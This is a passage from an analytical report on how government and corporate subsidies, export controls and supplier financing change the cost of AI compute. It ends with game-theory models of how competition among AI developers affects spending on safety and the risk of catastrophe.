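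Miao studies an American subsidy on its own, not as a response to a foreign one, but the results suggest how a rival's subsidy can become threatening. At a 20% risk of disruption, a 25% American subsidy makes consumers in other countries 4.6% better off, mostly because it speeds up innovation. If trade does break down, the same subsidy hurts them because it has drawn plants away to the United States. Rising tension can therefore turn an unchanged foreign subsidy from a benefit into a danger. The tension also gives many governments a reason to subsidise at the same time, which would look as if they were matching each other's subsidies.

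### Subsidies for computing capacity

Governments often compete less directly when they subsidise the use of chips. The European Union gives researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers through its AI factories, and it plans larger gigafactories. Britain has public AI computers, India subsidises chip rental, and some Chinese cities give companies compute vouchers.

These schemes mainly help local users, who cannot easily move to another country. A British university, for example, would not move to India for cheaper chips. A government without a scheme therefore loses little when another country starts one, and the bidding model hardly applies. Governments may still copy schemes that work, or build their own computers to avoid depending on American cloud companies. Since most of these schemes serve researchers, they affect the price of frontier compute much less than subsidies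 for chip plants or large data centres do.

The American tax write-off does subsidise frontier-scale AI computing. At the earlier estimate of $29 million per $1 billion of servers, it is worth about $600 million to a profitable company that fills a one-gigawatt data centre with servers. But it applies to many kinds of business equipment, so it is hard to see as a response to another country's AI policy.

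The Gulf states are competing for frontier data centres much more directly. Abu Dhabi is planning a five-gigawatt campus that will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster involving OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, SoftBank and the local AI company G42. In Saudi Arabia, Humain, an AI company owned by the state's investment fund, wants more than six gigawatts of data centres by 2034. The project it announced with Nvidia in October 2026 is for 84 megawatts, just over 1% of that target. These details come from The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*.

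The National puts the cost of the Abu Dhabi campus at more than $30 billion. Epoch AI's cost model implies that the servers alone would cost over $100 billion for five gigawatts, so the lower figure probably leaves out most of the chips. State ownership makes a subsidy possible because a government fund can accept a lower return than a private investor would. How much of any subsidy reaches developers depends on the rents they pay.

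### Raising a rival's costs

Export controls let a government improve its developers' chances without paying for more compute. In the earlier contest between two developers, paying half of one developer's compute costs raised its chance of winning to two thirds. If the government instead uses export controls to double the rival's compute costs, its own developer buys 22.2 units of compute and the rival buys 11.1. Each developer has the same chance of winning and the same profit as with the subsidy, but total compute is 33.3 units instead of 66.7 and taxpayers pay nothing.

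The example leaves out the sales that the country's chip makers lose and assumes that the rival cannot get chips elsewhere. China has depended on foreign technology more than its spending on chips might suggest. Goldberg and colleagues cite older figures that put its share at about 1% of the market for chip-making tools and 7% of the market for making chips. They also found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Controls on chip-making tools thus restrict the cross-border learning that makes one country's subsidies useful to another.

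In November 2026 the United States extended its controls on selling advanced chips to cover renting them out. It already restricted exports of these chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS (2026) said in its announcement of the new rule that such remote arrangements must not circumvent existing restrictions.

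Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The owner of a foreign data centre also needs permission to start renting chips that are already abroad to these companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

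Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, whoever the final customer is. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American cloud companies can therefore get chips more easily than local ones in those five countries, an advantage that does not appear in the records of any subsidy programme.

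The rule's legal basis is open to question. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by 22 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

Controls can also help the companies they are meant to hold back. The CHIPS Act bars the companies it subsidizes from expanding chip production in China. Miao finds that when trade breaks down, such limits can leave the Chinese market to Chinese producers, giving them the sales they need to catch up. Whether these sales outweigh the loss of foreign know-how depends on the size of the market and how well the limits stop technology from spreading.

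Matching subsidies lower the price of compute for both sides, while controls raise it for the rival. If chip output is fixed in the short run, controls may also make the chips that the rival cannot buy cheaper for everyone else. This difference in price effects is the important one for the argument about AI risk.

### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, the day after the export rule took effect, President Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He said otherwise "China will take all of them", and that his administration would block a proposed data centre in Finland. He also said he had not yet told his officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

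The threat is still far from being policy. Trump gave no rate or date, and Business Today's *'Tremendous tax'* notes that he did not say whether the tax would cover existing sites. Congress has the power to tax, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. If the worry is that Chinese companies will use American chips abroad, the new export rule addresses it more precisely than a tax on every foreign site, which would also apply to a data centre in Finland that serves only Finns.

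Such a tax would let a government compete with a foreign offer while paying a smaller subsidy. In the bidding example, region A had to offer a company $70 million to beat region B. If building in B incurred a $50 million tax, A would need to offer only $20 million, and the company would be $50 million worse off than without the tax.

Many data centres would not move to the United States, however, because American cloud companies build abroad partly to comply with local data laws and partly to be near their customers. For these projects, the tax would make compute more expensive or leave the market to foreign companies.

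Building data centres in the United States is becoming harder too. By 20 November, voters had favoured limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to Ballotpedia figures cited by IBTimes UK. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that Trump advised communities to welcome data centres and make the companies pay. If local governments charge more and Washington taxes building abroad, developers will pay more wherever they build.

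In the Gulf, business people and academics interviewed by The National mostly described the threat as an opportunity. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, called the unpredictability of American policy both a risk and a tremendous opportunity, as companies look for more stable places to put their data. The head of Strataphy, a Saudi cooling company, said that limits on its American competitors would be fantastic news, but he did not expect such sweeping limits.

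Their optimism is more justified for local suppliers than for the largest campuses. Stargate UAE relies on OpenAI and Oracle as well as Nvidia's chips, and an American tax could fall on the companies that Abu Dhabi has attracted. None of the people quoted speaks for a Gulf government, so their comments are weak evidence of how those governments would respond.

### Countries outside the race

One view is that only the United States and China are racing, while other countries want access to the technology, a share of the business or protection from being cut off. The contest model gives this view some support, since a player with little hope of winning does best to save its money. Accounts of AI rivalry, however, often describe a race that every government has joined.

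Goldberg and colleagues found negligible spending on chips outside China, the United States, Japan, South Korea, India and Europe. Countries with less money often chose a narrower task. Brazil, Thailand and Russia supported the packaging and testing of chips, the last stage of production. Taiwan became indispensable by making chips that other companies design, and accounted for 56% of the wafers in the study's price data. Chiara Spina of the business school Insead suggested to The National that the United Arab Emirates could specialise in data centres that the American government trusts. In November the country was one of nine partners of the United States that pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology.

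A country that depends on an ally may even pay for that ally's chip plants. Under a trade and investment agreement with the United States, Japan will provide up to $21 billion for two plants in New York State that GlobalFoundries will run, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award*. That is more than the $14.9 billion for Japan's own programmes in 2020 and 2021. Bown and Wang think the United States could press Japan so hard in the 1980s partly because Japan relied on it for military protection. The same is probably true today. Analysts who only count subsidies would miss this relationship or mistake it for Japan competing with the United States.

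India's chip spending is the hardest to reconcile with the view that other countries have stayed out of the competition. India ranks fourth in the world for chip spending despite having had almost no chip industry, and it cannot expect to overtake Taiwan soon. But its stated goals include growth and secure supplies, neither of which requires outcompeting other countries.

Most governments are not trying to build the best AI, but they may still subsidise compute because they compete with one another for the companies that are. The Saudi and Emirati campuses could serve many of the same customers, so each government has reason to match the other's terms, whether or not it cares who wins between Washington and Beijing. Developers pay less for compute in Abu Dhabi if its government is bidding against Riyadh, just as they would if it were racing China.

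## Subsidised compute among firms

Private companies also make compute cheaper for AI developers, usually in return for shares, long contracts or technical information. The suppliers are mainly cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and chip makers, such as Nvidia. Some sell their own AI models, so they compete with the developers they support.

### How a supplier makes compute cheaper

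The simplest way to subsidise compute is a cloud credit. Suppose a cloud company gives a start-up $100,000 of free computing time. This costs the company little more than the electricity if the machines would otherwise have stood idle, but the full $100,000 if it has to turn away a paying customer. The company hopes that the start-up will build its software around these machines and stay when the credit runs out.

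Large developers negotiate discounts from cloud providers. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, examined internal documents from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and from Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) says that some of the discounts were significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones, which were already large. Google, for example, advertised about 56% off some AI machines for customers who committed for three years. The staff did not study what other big customers had negotiated in private, so these developers may not have had special treatment.

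A supplier can also invest in a developer that then spends the money on the supplier's machines. FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company pays $1 billion for shares in a developer, the developer spends all of it on the company's cloud, and the computing costs $600 million to provide. The cash comes back as revenue, so the company has in effect bought $1 billion of shares for $600 million. But if another customer would have paid $1 billion for the same computing, the shares cost the full $1 billion. One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. That option limits its loss, but also means the machines had other uses.

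A supplier's investment in a developer is a subsidy if the supplier overpays for the shares or adds a discount. At a fair price it is not, because the developer gives up shares worth as much as the money it receives, but the investment can still let the developer buy compute it could not otherwise have afforded.

Developers can subsidise customers by selling subscriptions for less than they cost to serve. Anthropic does not seem to do this on average. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. This estimate excludes the cost of training models, and some heavy users may still pay less than they cost to serve. Free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cost at most $640 million over the same six months, about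 7% of the company's compute bill.

### Amazon and Anthropic, step by step

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, and the documents contain many of the terms of its deal with Amazon.

Amazon first invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Its accounts record $8 billion of these notes between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon has invested more since. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* gives a total of $13 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives about $18 billion.

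In return for computing capacity, Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. If it used only $80 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $30 billion. It can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach.

Amazon then lends Anthropic up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion, as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones. Mint says Anthropic has to meet these milestones, while capefearadvisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report, says Amazon has to meet them by delivering the compute. In both accounts, Anthropic receives the loans as its computing bills grow.

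Some of Anthropic's customers also buy access to Claude through Amazon, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic paid cloud companies about 16 cents for each dollar of sales made through them in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

Amazon earns cloud revenue and sales fees from its partnership with Anthropic, and it owns part of the company. The first $8 billion it invested was worth about $74 billion on paper by April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon has no votes or board seat, and it cannot own more than 12% of Anthropic. It also gets information that other cloud companies may not have. FTC staff found that such partnerships gave cloud companies information about developers' future computing needs, and Anthropic helps Amazon improve its chips.

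Amazon's money cannot pay for the whole contract, although critics call these deals circular. The investments and loans that Mint lists, including an option to invest another $20 billion, would total $48 billion if Amazon made them all, which is less than half of what Anthropic has promised to spend. Customers and other investors have to supply the rest. The economist Dean Baker replies that Amazon's backing also helped persuade the other investors, and *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) makes the same point about Google. This effect is plausible but hard to quantify.

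Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, when its compute bill was about $9 billion. But by November it had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports these figures and says that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and other partners planned to buy $26 billion of new shares. Anthropic's suppliers could thus fund more than a third of that year's commitments.

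### Nvidia and the supplier's guarantee

Nvidia has changed how it finances OpenAI several times. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later described as "never a commitment". It invested $30 billion instead, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*, and then discussed guaranteeing $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre in Ohio. Liu and Mishra's *Who's paying whom?* gives a later figure of up to $105 billion for the guarantee.

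Nvidia pays nothing up front for a guarantee, but it must cover losses up to the agreed limit if OpenAI fails to pay. Lenders and landlords take less risk, so they can offer better terms. If the guarantee lowered the annual financing rate on $105 billion by two percentage points, OpenAI would save $2.1 billion a year. The saving is a subsidy only to the extent that Nvidia charges less for the guarantee than a fair price for the risk.

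Other chip makers have made similar deals. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply computing capacity worth more than $20 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic.

The main danger is that a supplier's losses would all come at once. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in developers would lose value and lenders would call on its guarantees. *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers* (Jacobs) describes the comparison with Lucent, a telecoms supplier that lent heavily to its customers in the late 1990s and then collapsed. Nvidia rejects the comparison and says it does not rely on such financing to increase revenue. Now that Huang has left, Baker expects demand for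 Nvidia's chips to fall sharply if his successor is less willing to finance customers. Such a fall would be good evidence that the financing had increased total purchases of compute.

### Do cloud companies respond to one another?

*Kružne milijarde*, an article in the Croatian business weekly Lider, says that Amazon and Google backed Anthropic in response to Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI. The order of the main cloud investments fits that account. The table combines figures from Lider, Baker and tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*.

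| When | Investor | Developer | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Microsoft | OpenAI | $10 billion |
| Later in 2023 | Amazon | Anthropic | Up to $4 billion |
| Later in 2023 | Google | Anthropic | Up to $2 billion |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion |
| 2026 | Amazon | Anthropic | $5 billion |
| 2026 | Google | Anthropic | $10 billion |
| 2026 | Amazon | OpenAI | $15 billion, with $35 billion more possible |

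As with governments, though, the order of events is weak evidence that one firm was responding to another. Google had already put $550 million into Anthropic when it offered the $2 billion. FTC staff found stronger evidence in internal documents, where one cloud company wrote that working closely with its partner developer would help it "compete and win against tough competition" from a rival whose name the FTC redacted. Rivalry was therefore a motive for at least one partnership, but this does not establish that the company would have raised its offer if the rival had raised its own.

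The later deals look less like a contest between two camps. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic while holding a stake of about $135 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon has also invested in both developers. Each company is helping the main rival of the developer it already backed, which would be odd if they were competing for a single prize. When Microsoft announced its investment, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that it would give customers more choice and that the companies would increasingly be one another's customers. He had good reason to sound friendly, but Anthropic's agreement to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft supports what he said.

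Shared demand is a simpler explanation than matching for much of the growth in cloud companies' capital spending. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, or about $269 billion in all. If Anthropic's sales grow faster than expected, all three companies have a reason to build more data centres, even if none of them pays attention to the others. Increases in their capital spending in the same quarter are therefore poor evidence that they are matching each other. Anthropic also says its customers want more than its compute can serve, so a supplier can sell Anthropic more compute without taking business from another supplier.

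A clearer test of matching would be to check whether one cloud company improves its terms soon after a rival does, while its own orders are unchanged. Outsiders cannot run this test because the discounts are confidential. The bidding model suggests that matching should be strongest for small start-ups, which often use a single cloud, and weaker for Anthropic, which uses several.

Private subsidies also lower the general price of compute less than they seem to. When capacity is short, a discount for one developer leaves less compute for the others. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that the partnerships could deprive start-ups of key inputs. The deals make compute cheaper for everyone only if they lead suppliers to build more capacity.

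### Who keeps a public subsidy

A shortage also affects who benefits when a government subsidises compute. Suppose every buyer gets $1 for each hour of computing. Let D be the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%, and S the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1%. In a competitive market, a small subsidy raises the price that sellers charge by about

D/(D + S) dollars.

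If the elasticity of demand (D) is 1 and the elasticity of supply (S) is only 0.25, because new data centres take years to build, a one-dollar subsidy to buyers raises the price by 80 cents and leaves them with 20 cents. If suppliers have time to expand and S is 3, the price rises by 25 cents and buyers keep 75. The split is the same if the government pays the sellers. A state tax break for data-centre owners may therefore do little for the developers who rent from them until more capacity opens. These figures are only a rough guide, since a few companies dominate the cloud market and a small scheme for start-ups would barely move the price.

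A supplier can respond by changing more than its price. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a developer that supplies an AI model to a business, which adapts it for its own customers. The developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, meaning how much information and how many tools and rights it gives the business. Openness makes the model cheaper to adapt, but also makes it easier for the business to switch to a rival's model later. The business learns more about the model as it uses it, which makes staying more attractive.

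In one numerical example, the developer initially charges either 0.8 or 2.5 per use, and the government pays the business 0.5 per use. Without the subsidy, some developers would charge the low fee so that the business used the model a lot and came to depend on it. The subsidy increases use even at the high fee, which makes that fee more attractive. If the developer switches to the high fee, the business pays 2.0 per use after the subsidy, compared with 0.8 without it, and gets a less open model. The business then does less to adapt the model, and society is worse off even before counting the cost of the subsidy.

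A different developer might start with the high fee and limited openness. The subsidy can lead it to open up fully and accept that the business will leave later. Both developers, the business and consumers then gain, though taxpayers still pay for the subsidy. Each case arises only when the strength of the business's learning falls within a certain range. The model also limits the developer to two fees, so it cannot show whether the developer would raise its fee slightly instead. Xu and colleagues study subsidies for using AI models, and grants for compute could work differently.

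Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study compute subsidies in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. In their model, a supplier trains its AI model further on data from two competing firms, which sell the improved versions to consumers. When the government pays a share of the supplier's computing cost, the supplier lowers its price, the firms use more data, their products improve and consumers always gain.

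The gain does not always cover the cost. If the firms use V₁ and V₂ units of data, and c is the supplier's cost coefficient for computing, the government pays

x × c × (V₁² + V₂²).

The subsidy bill rises with the square of each firm's data, so it quadruples when both firms double their data. Qian and colleagues find that consumers can gain more than the government spends only if computing and preparing data are cheap enough and the subsidy rate is not too high. Their test leaves out the firms' profits, so a subsidy that fails it could still benefit the country as a whole.

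As compute gets cheaper, a subsidy can go from failing the test to passing it. This is awkward for a government that wants to help only while compute is expensive, because following the test could lead it to start subsidising just as prices were falling, and so push them down further.

### Does public money replace private money?

A subsidy can raise total spending on compute while leading companies to spend less of their own money. Let x again be the share of the cost that the government pays, and let b be the but-for share of the subsidised purchases. For each dollar of subsidised compute, companies pay 1 − x dollars with the subsidy and would have paid 1 − b dollars without it, so their own spending rises only if b is greater than x.

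Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan a year to cover up to half of companies' compute costs, according to Qian and colleagues. At the full rate, that supports 1 billion yuan of compute. Evaluators of Georgia's data-centre exemption estimated a but-for share of 30%, meaning that 30% of the activity would not have happened without the exemption. At that share, Shenzhen's companies would have spent 700 million yuan without the scheme and would spend 500 million with it, so 300 million yuan of the subsidy would pay for extra compute and 200 million would replace private spending. Beijing covers up to 30%, so at its full rate and the same but-for share, private spending would not change. Nobody has established that the Georgian figure applies to China, but the comparison shows that a subsidy replaces private spending when its rate exceeds the but-for share.

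Research on other subsidies gives some reason for caution. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which subsidised fertiliser partly displaced commercial purchases, and another in which more generous housing vouchers raised rents but barely improved housing quality. Compute vouchers probably add the most when they go to researchers and start-ups that could not have paid for much compute themselves.

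### Inviting governments to bid

An AI developer can prompt governments to offer subsidies by inviting several of them to propose sites, just as Apple drew an offer from North Carolina by favouring Virginia.

Suppose five regions have equally good sites and value a data centre at $100 million, $90 million, $80 million, $70 million and $60 million. The winner has to offer $60 million if the developer invites only the first and last regions, but $90 million if it invites all five. Inviting the other three therefore earns the developer an extra $30 million, even though none of them wins.

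A developer's bargaining position is weaker if it needs several sites at once. With three data centres to place, each winner only has to beat the fourth region's $70 million. With five, every region gets one without having to offer anything. Developers that are short of compute and rushing to build wherever they can find electricity therefore have less bargaining power than the size of their projects suggests.

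National partnerships can work differently because some governments want computing capacity in their own country, for instance to keep control of their data. A developer can offer each country its own data centre. These countries have little reason to match one another's subsidies, but each may have to accept the developer's terms if few other companies can supply models as good.

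## How rivalry affects spending on safety

A developer that gets cheaper compute can use it to make its AI systems safer or to get ahead of its rivals. Safety investment includes staff, time and compute as well as money. Most models of AI rivalry predict that competing developers invest less in safety than they would if they decided together. The models differ on how large the shortfall is and on when rivals would hold back.

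### The precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) sets out the best-known model of how rivalry affects spending on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. In the model, each developer has a capability c, representing its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows.

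If there is a disaster, every developer gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between developers. Developers don't mind who wins if e is 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the developers know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Losing would give it (1 − e) × s. The runner-up is content to lose only if

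s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead, Δ, divided by the enmity, e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader would suffer from a disaster too and would like to be safer. But if it chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.4 and get a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing.

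Close races are therefore more dangerous, and races tend to be closer when there are more developers. If each of n developers has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead is 1/(n + 1). The table uses Bova and colleagues' formula for average disaster risk.

| Developers | Risk if losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Risk if losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
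| 2 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% |

Knowing more about the race can make it riskier. Suppose e is 1 and neither of two developers knows its own capability or the other's. Each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%, compared with 67% when both capabilities are known. Without that information, a developer that cuts safety slightly improves its chance of winning, but it also takes on unnecessary risk if it would have won anyway. A developer that knows it is barely ahead has to give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead.

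These risks are much too high to be forecasts, because the model assumes a winner that takes no safety precautions always causes a disaster. Developers in the model also choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's choice.

### Taking time as a safety investment

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how fast developers choose to go. Each developer divides its compute between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, so the only way for a developer to learn more about safety before reaching a given level of capability is to take longer to get there.

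The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. When three developers race, they put 50% of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that limits capability research for every competing developer. The rule that gives the three the highest joint payoff allows only 0.06% of compute for capability research, which lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

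Gan attributes the gap to two causes. One is competition for a commercial prize, which a developer is more likely to win if it arrives early. The other is that a catastrophe caused by one developer would destroy all three businesses, but each developer counts only the loss of its own.

In Gan's numbers, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% of a developer's payoff because money is worth more sooner, and another 2.5% because the developer is more likely to win. The developer bears only a third of the expected loss, so it keeps speeding up until saving one more month adds 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, to the cumulative hazard (roughly, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period). Under a common rule, all developers arrive together, so nobody's odds improve, and they stop speeding up when saving one more month adds 0.25%. Racing developers thus accept 33 times as much danger for each month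 they save.

The table shows what happens when Gan removes either force. The 37-month figure comes from putting the research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Forces at work | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and harm to others | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Harm to others only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
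| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed second, for an average of 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other, since ignoring two thirds of the danger triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. If Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the three figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%.

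### Where the 18 and 69 months come from

Only the 69 months are a result of the model. Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75% risk, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and sets how strongly the prize depends on speed so that half is their best choice.

Developers can finish with only 0.06% of their compute because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Over 69 months it grows nearly 2,900-fold, so 0.06% of the final amount is more than all the compute the developers started with.

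In an appendix, Gan tests slower growth, with compute doubling every 20 months. Removing the contest first would then close 89% of the gap instead of 91%, but the appendix gives no new figure for the 69-month slowdown. If the allowed share stayed at 0.06%, Gan's formula would imply a slowdown of about 141 months. The best common rule would probably allow a different share, so this figure is only an indication of how much the length of the slowdown depends on compute growth.

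The prize for arriving early also has a large effect on how long racing takes and how risky it is. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. Racing takes 29 months with a 49% risk if arrival dates matter half as much, and 15 months with an 81% risk if they matter twice as much.

If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for others are enough in the model to push developers beyond the assumed 50%, so a contest is not needed to explain the race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys do not cover a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier, but Gan's emphasis on the prize still depends on a fairly pessimistic view of the danger.

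### When one developer slows down

If one of Gan's three developers adopts the 0.06% limit alone, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. The developer that adopts the limit loses almost all chance of winning the prize.

Rivals do not always slow down when one developer does. Near a tie, they match a small change in speed only if the prize is large enough compared with the value each developer keeps whoever wins. The prize must be more than three times that value with three developers, and more than 15 times with five. Below that level, rivals speed up when one developer slows down. With five or more developers at the frontier, a small unilateral slowdown could therefore easily lead rivals to speed up, contrary to its purpose.

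Spending more on safety also reduces risk less than it seems to. Gan finds that if every developer had to put 25% of its compute into safety research, racing developers would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, using compute that would have served customers. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they would speed up and leave it at 66%.

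These results matter for the claim that cheaper compute raises risk. Even if a developer spends part of its savings on safety, pressure from rivals and its own wish to win may lead it to give up some of the added safety to develop AI faster.

### How the number of developers matters

In Gan's baseline, two racing developers take 28 months and run a 53% risk, while four or five take 15 months and run an 81% risk. With each additional rival, a developer has more of the prize to win from others and bears a smaller share of the harm. The baseline assumes that the number of developers doesn't affect the total danger at a given speed. If each developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may go somewhat slower as the number grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan tested, which had up to five developers.

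According to Gan's summary, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) holds the industry's total resources fixed and finds that dividing them among more developers shifts them towards speed. In Gan's model, each newcomer brings its own compute. Both approaches and the precipice model suggest that a subsidy that brings another developer to the frontier could raise risk even if the existing developers receive nothing.

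In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play a race with two to five players. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern varied by model. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

### When rivals hold back

Developers that can observe and respond to each other may restrain themselves without a regulator. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than a racing developer. There is no danger as long as the more advanced developer stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both developers' profits.

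Suppose racing raises a developer's own profit by 40% a year and its rival's profit falls by 20% a year as a result. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing developer. If both race, profits grow by 20% a year; if both keep to the pace of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they grow by 10%. Suppose also that the risk is constant once capabilities have outrun safety. The outcome depends on how large it is:

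- Below 10% a year, the extra growth is worth the danger. Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting restraint is not.
- Between 10% and 20%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both developers would be better off pacing, but a developer whose rival always races does best to race too.
- Above 20%, even a developer facing a rival that always races would gain by slowing down for a while. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but unconditional racing is not.

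The upper limit is 20% because a developer that keeps to the safe pace gives up half of its 40% growth, and its rival's racing hurts it whether or not it races too.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety advanced three quarters as fast as a racing developer, the two limits would fall to 5% and 10%. Gan finds instead that better safety research encourages speed. The results differ partly because the safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises with faster safety research, so developers give up less by keeping to it. Neither model lets developers choose how much to spend on safety research.

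Whether developers race therefore depends heavily on how dangerous they think it is. An executive who thinks the yearly risk of disaster is 5% has reason to race, while one who thinks it is 15% might hold back if a rival also held back. The result also assumes that a disaster would ruin the developer that caused it. If most of the damage fell on other people, the developer would give it too little weight.

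### Knowing what a rival has built

AI companies often have models that they have not yet released. Fudenberg and Koh find that this secrecy makes pacing harder, because a developer can build a lead before its rival notices and responds.

In the example above, where developers discount future profits by 25% a year, pacing at a yearly risk of 11% can last only if they learn of each other's progress within about eight months. At a yearly risk of 15%, pacing could last even with a delay of about four years. Openness is therefore most valuable when restraint is only just worthwhile.

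This seems to contradict the precipice model, in which knowledge of rivals could raise the risk. Developers in that model choose once, so they can use the knowledge only to cut safety to fit the size of their lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can also use it to respond to a rival that breaks away. Real developers make these choices repeatedly, so the newer result is the better guide for them, though news that a rival is close behind could still frighten a leader into cutting safety.

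Gan considers an extreme kind of openness, in which every developer publishes its capability research immediately. No developer could then get ahead, each would bear the full danger of its own work, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Actual releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too, so publishing some models openly would not have the same effect.

### Copying between connected developers

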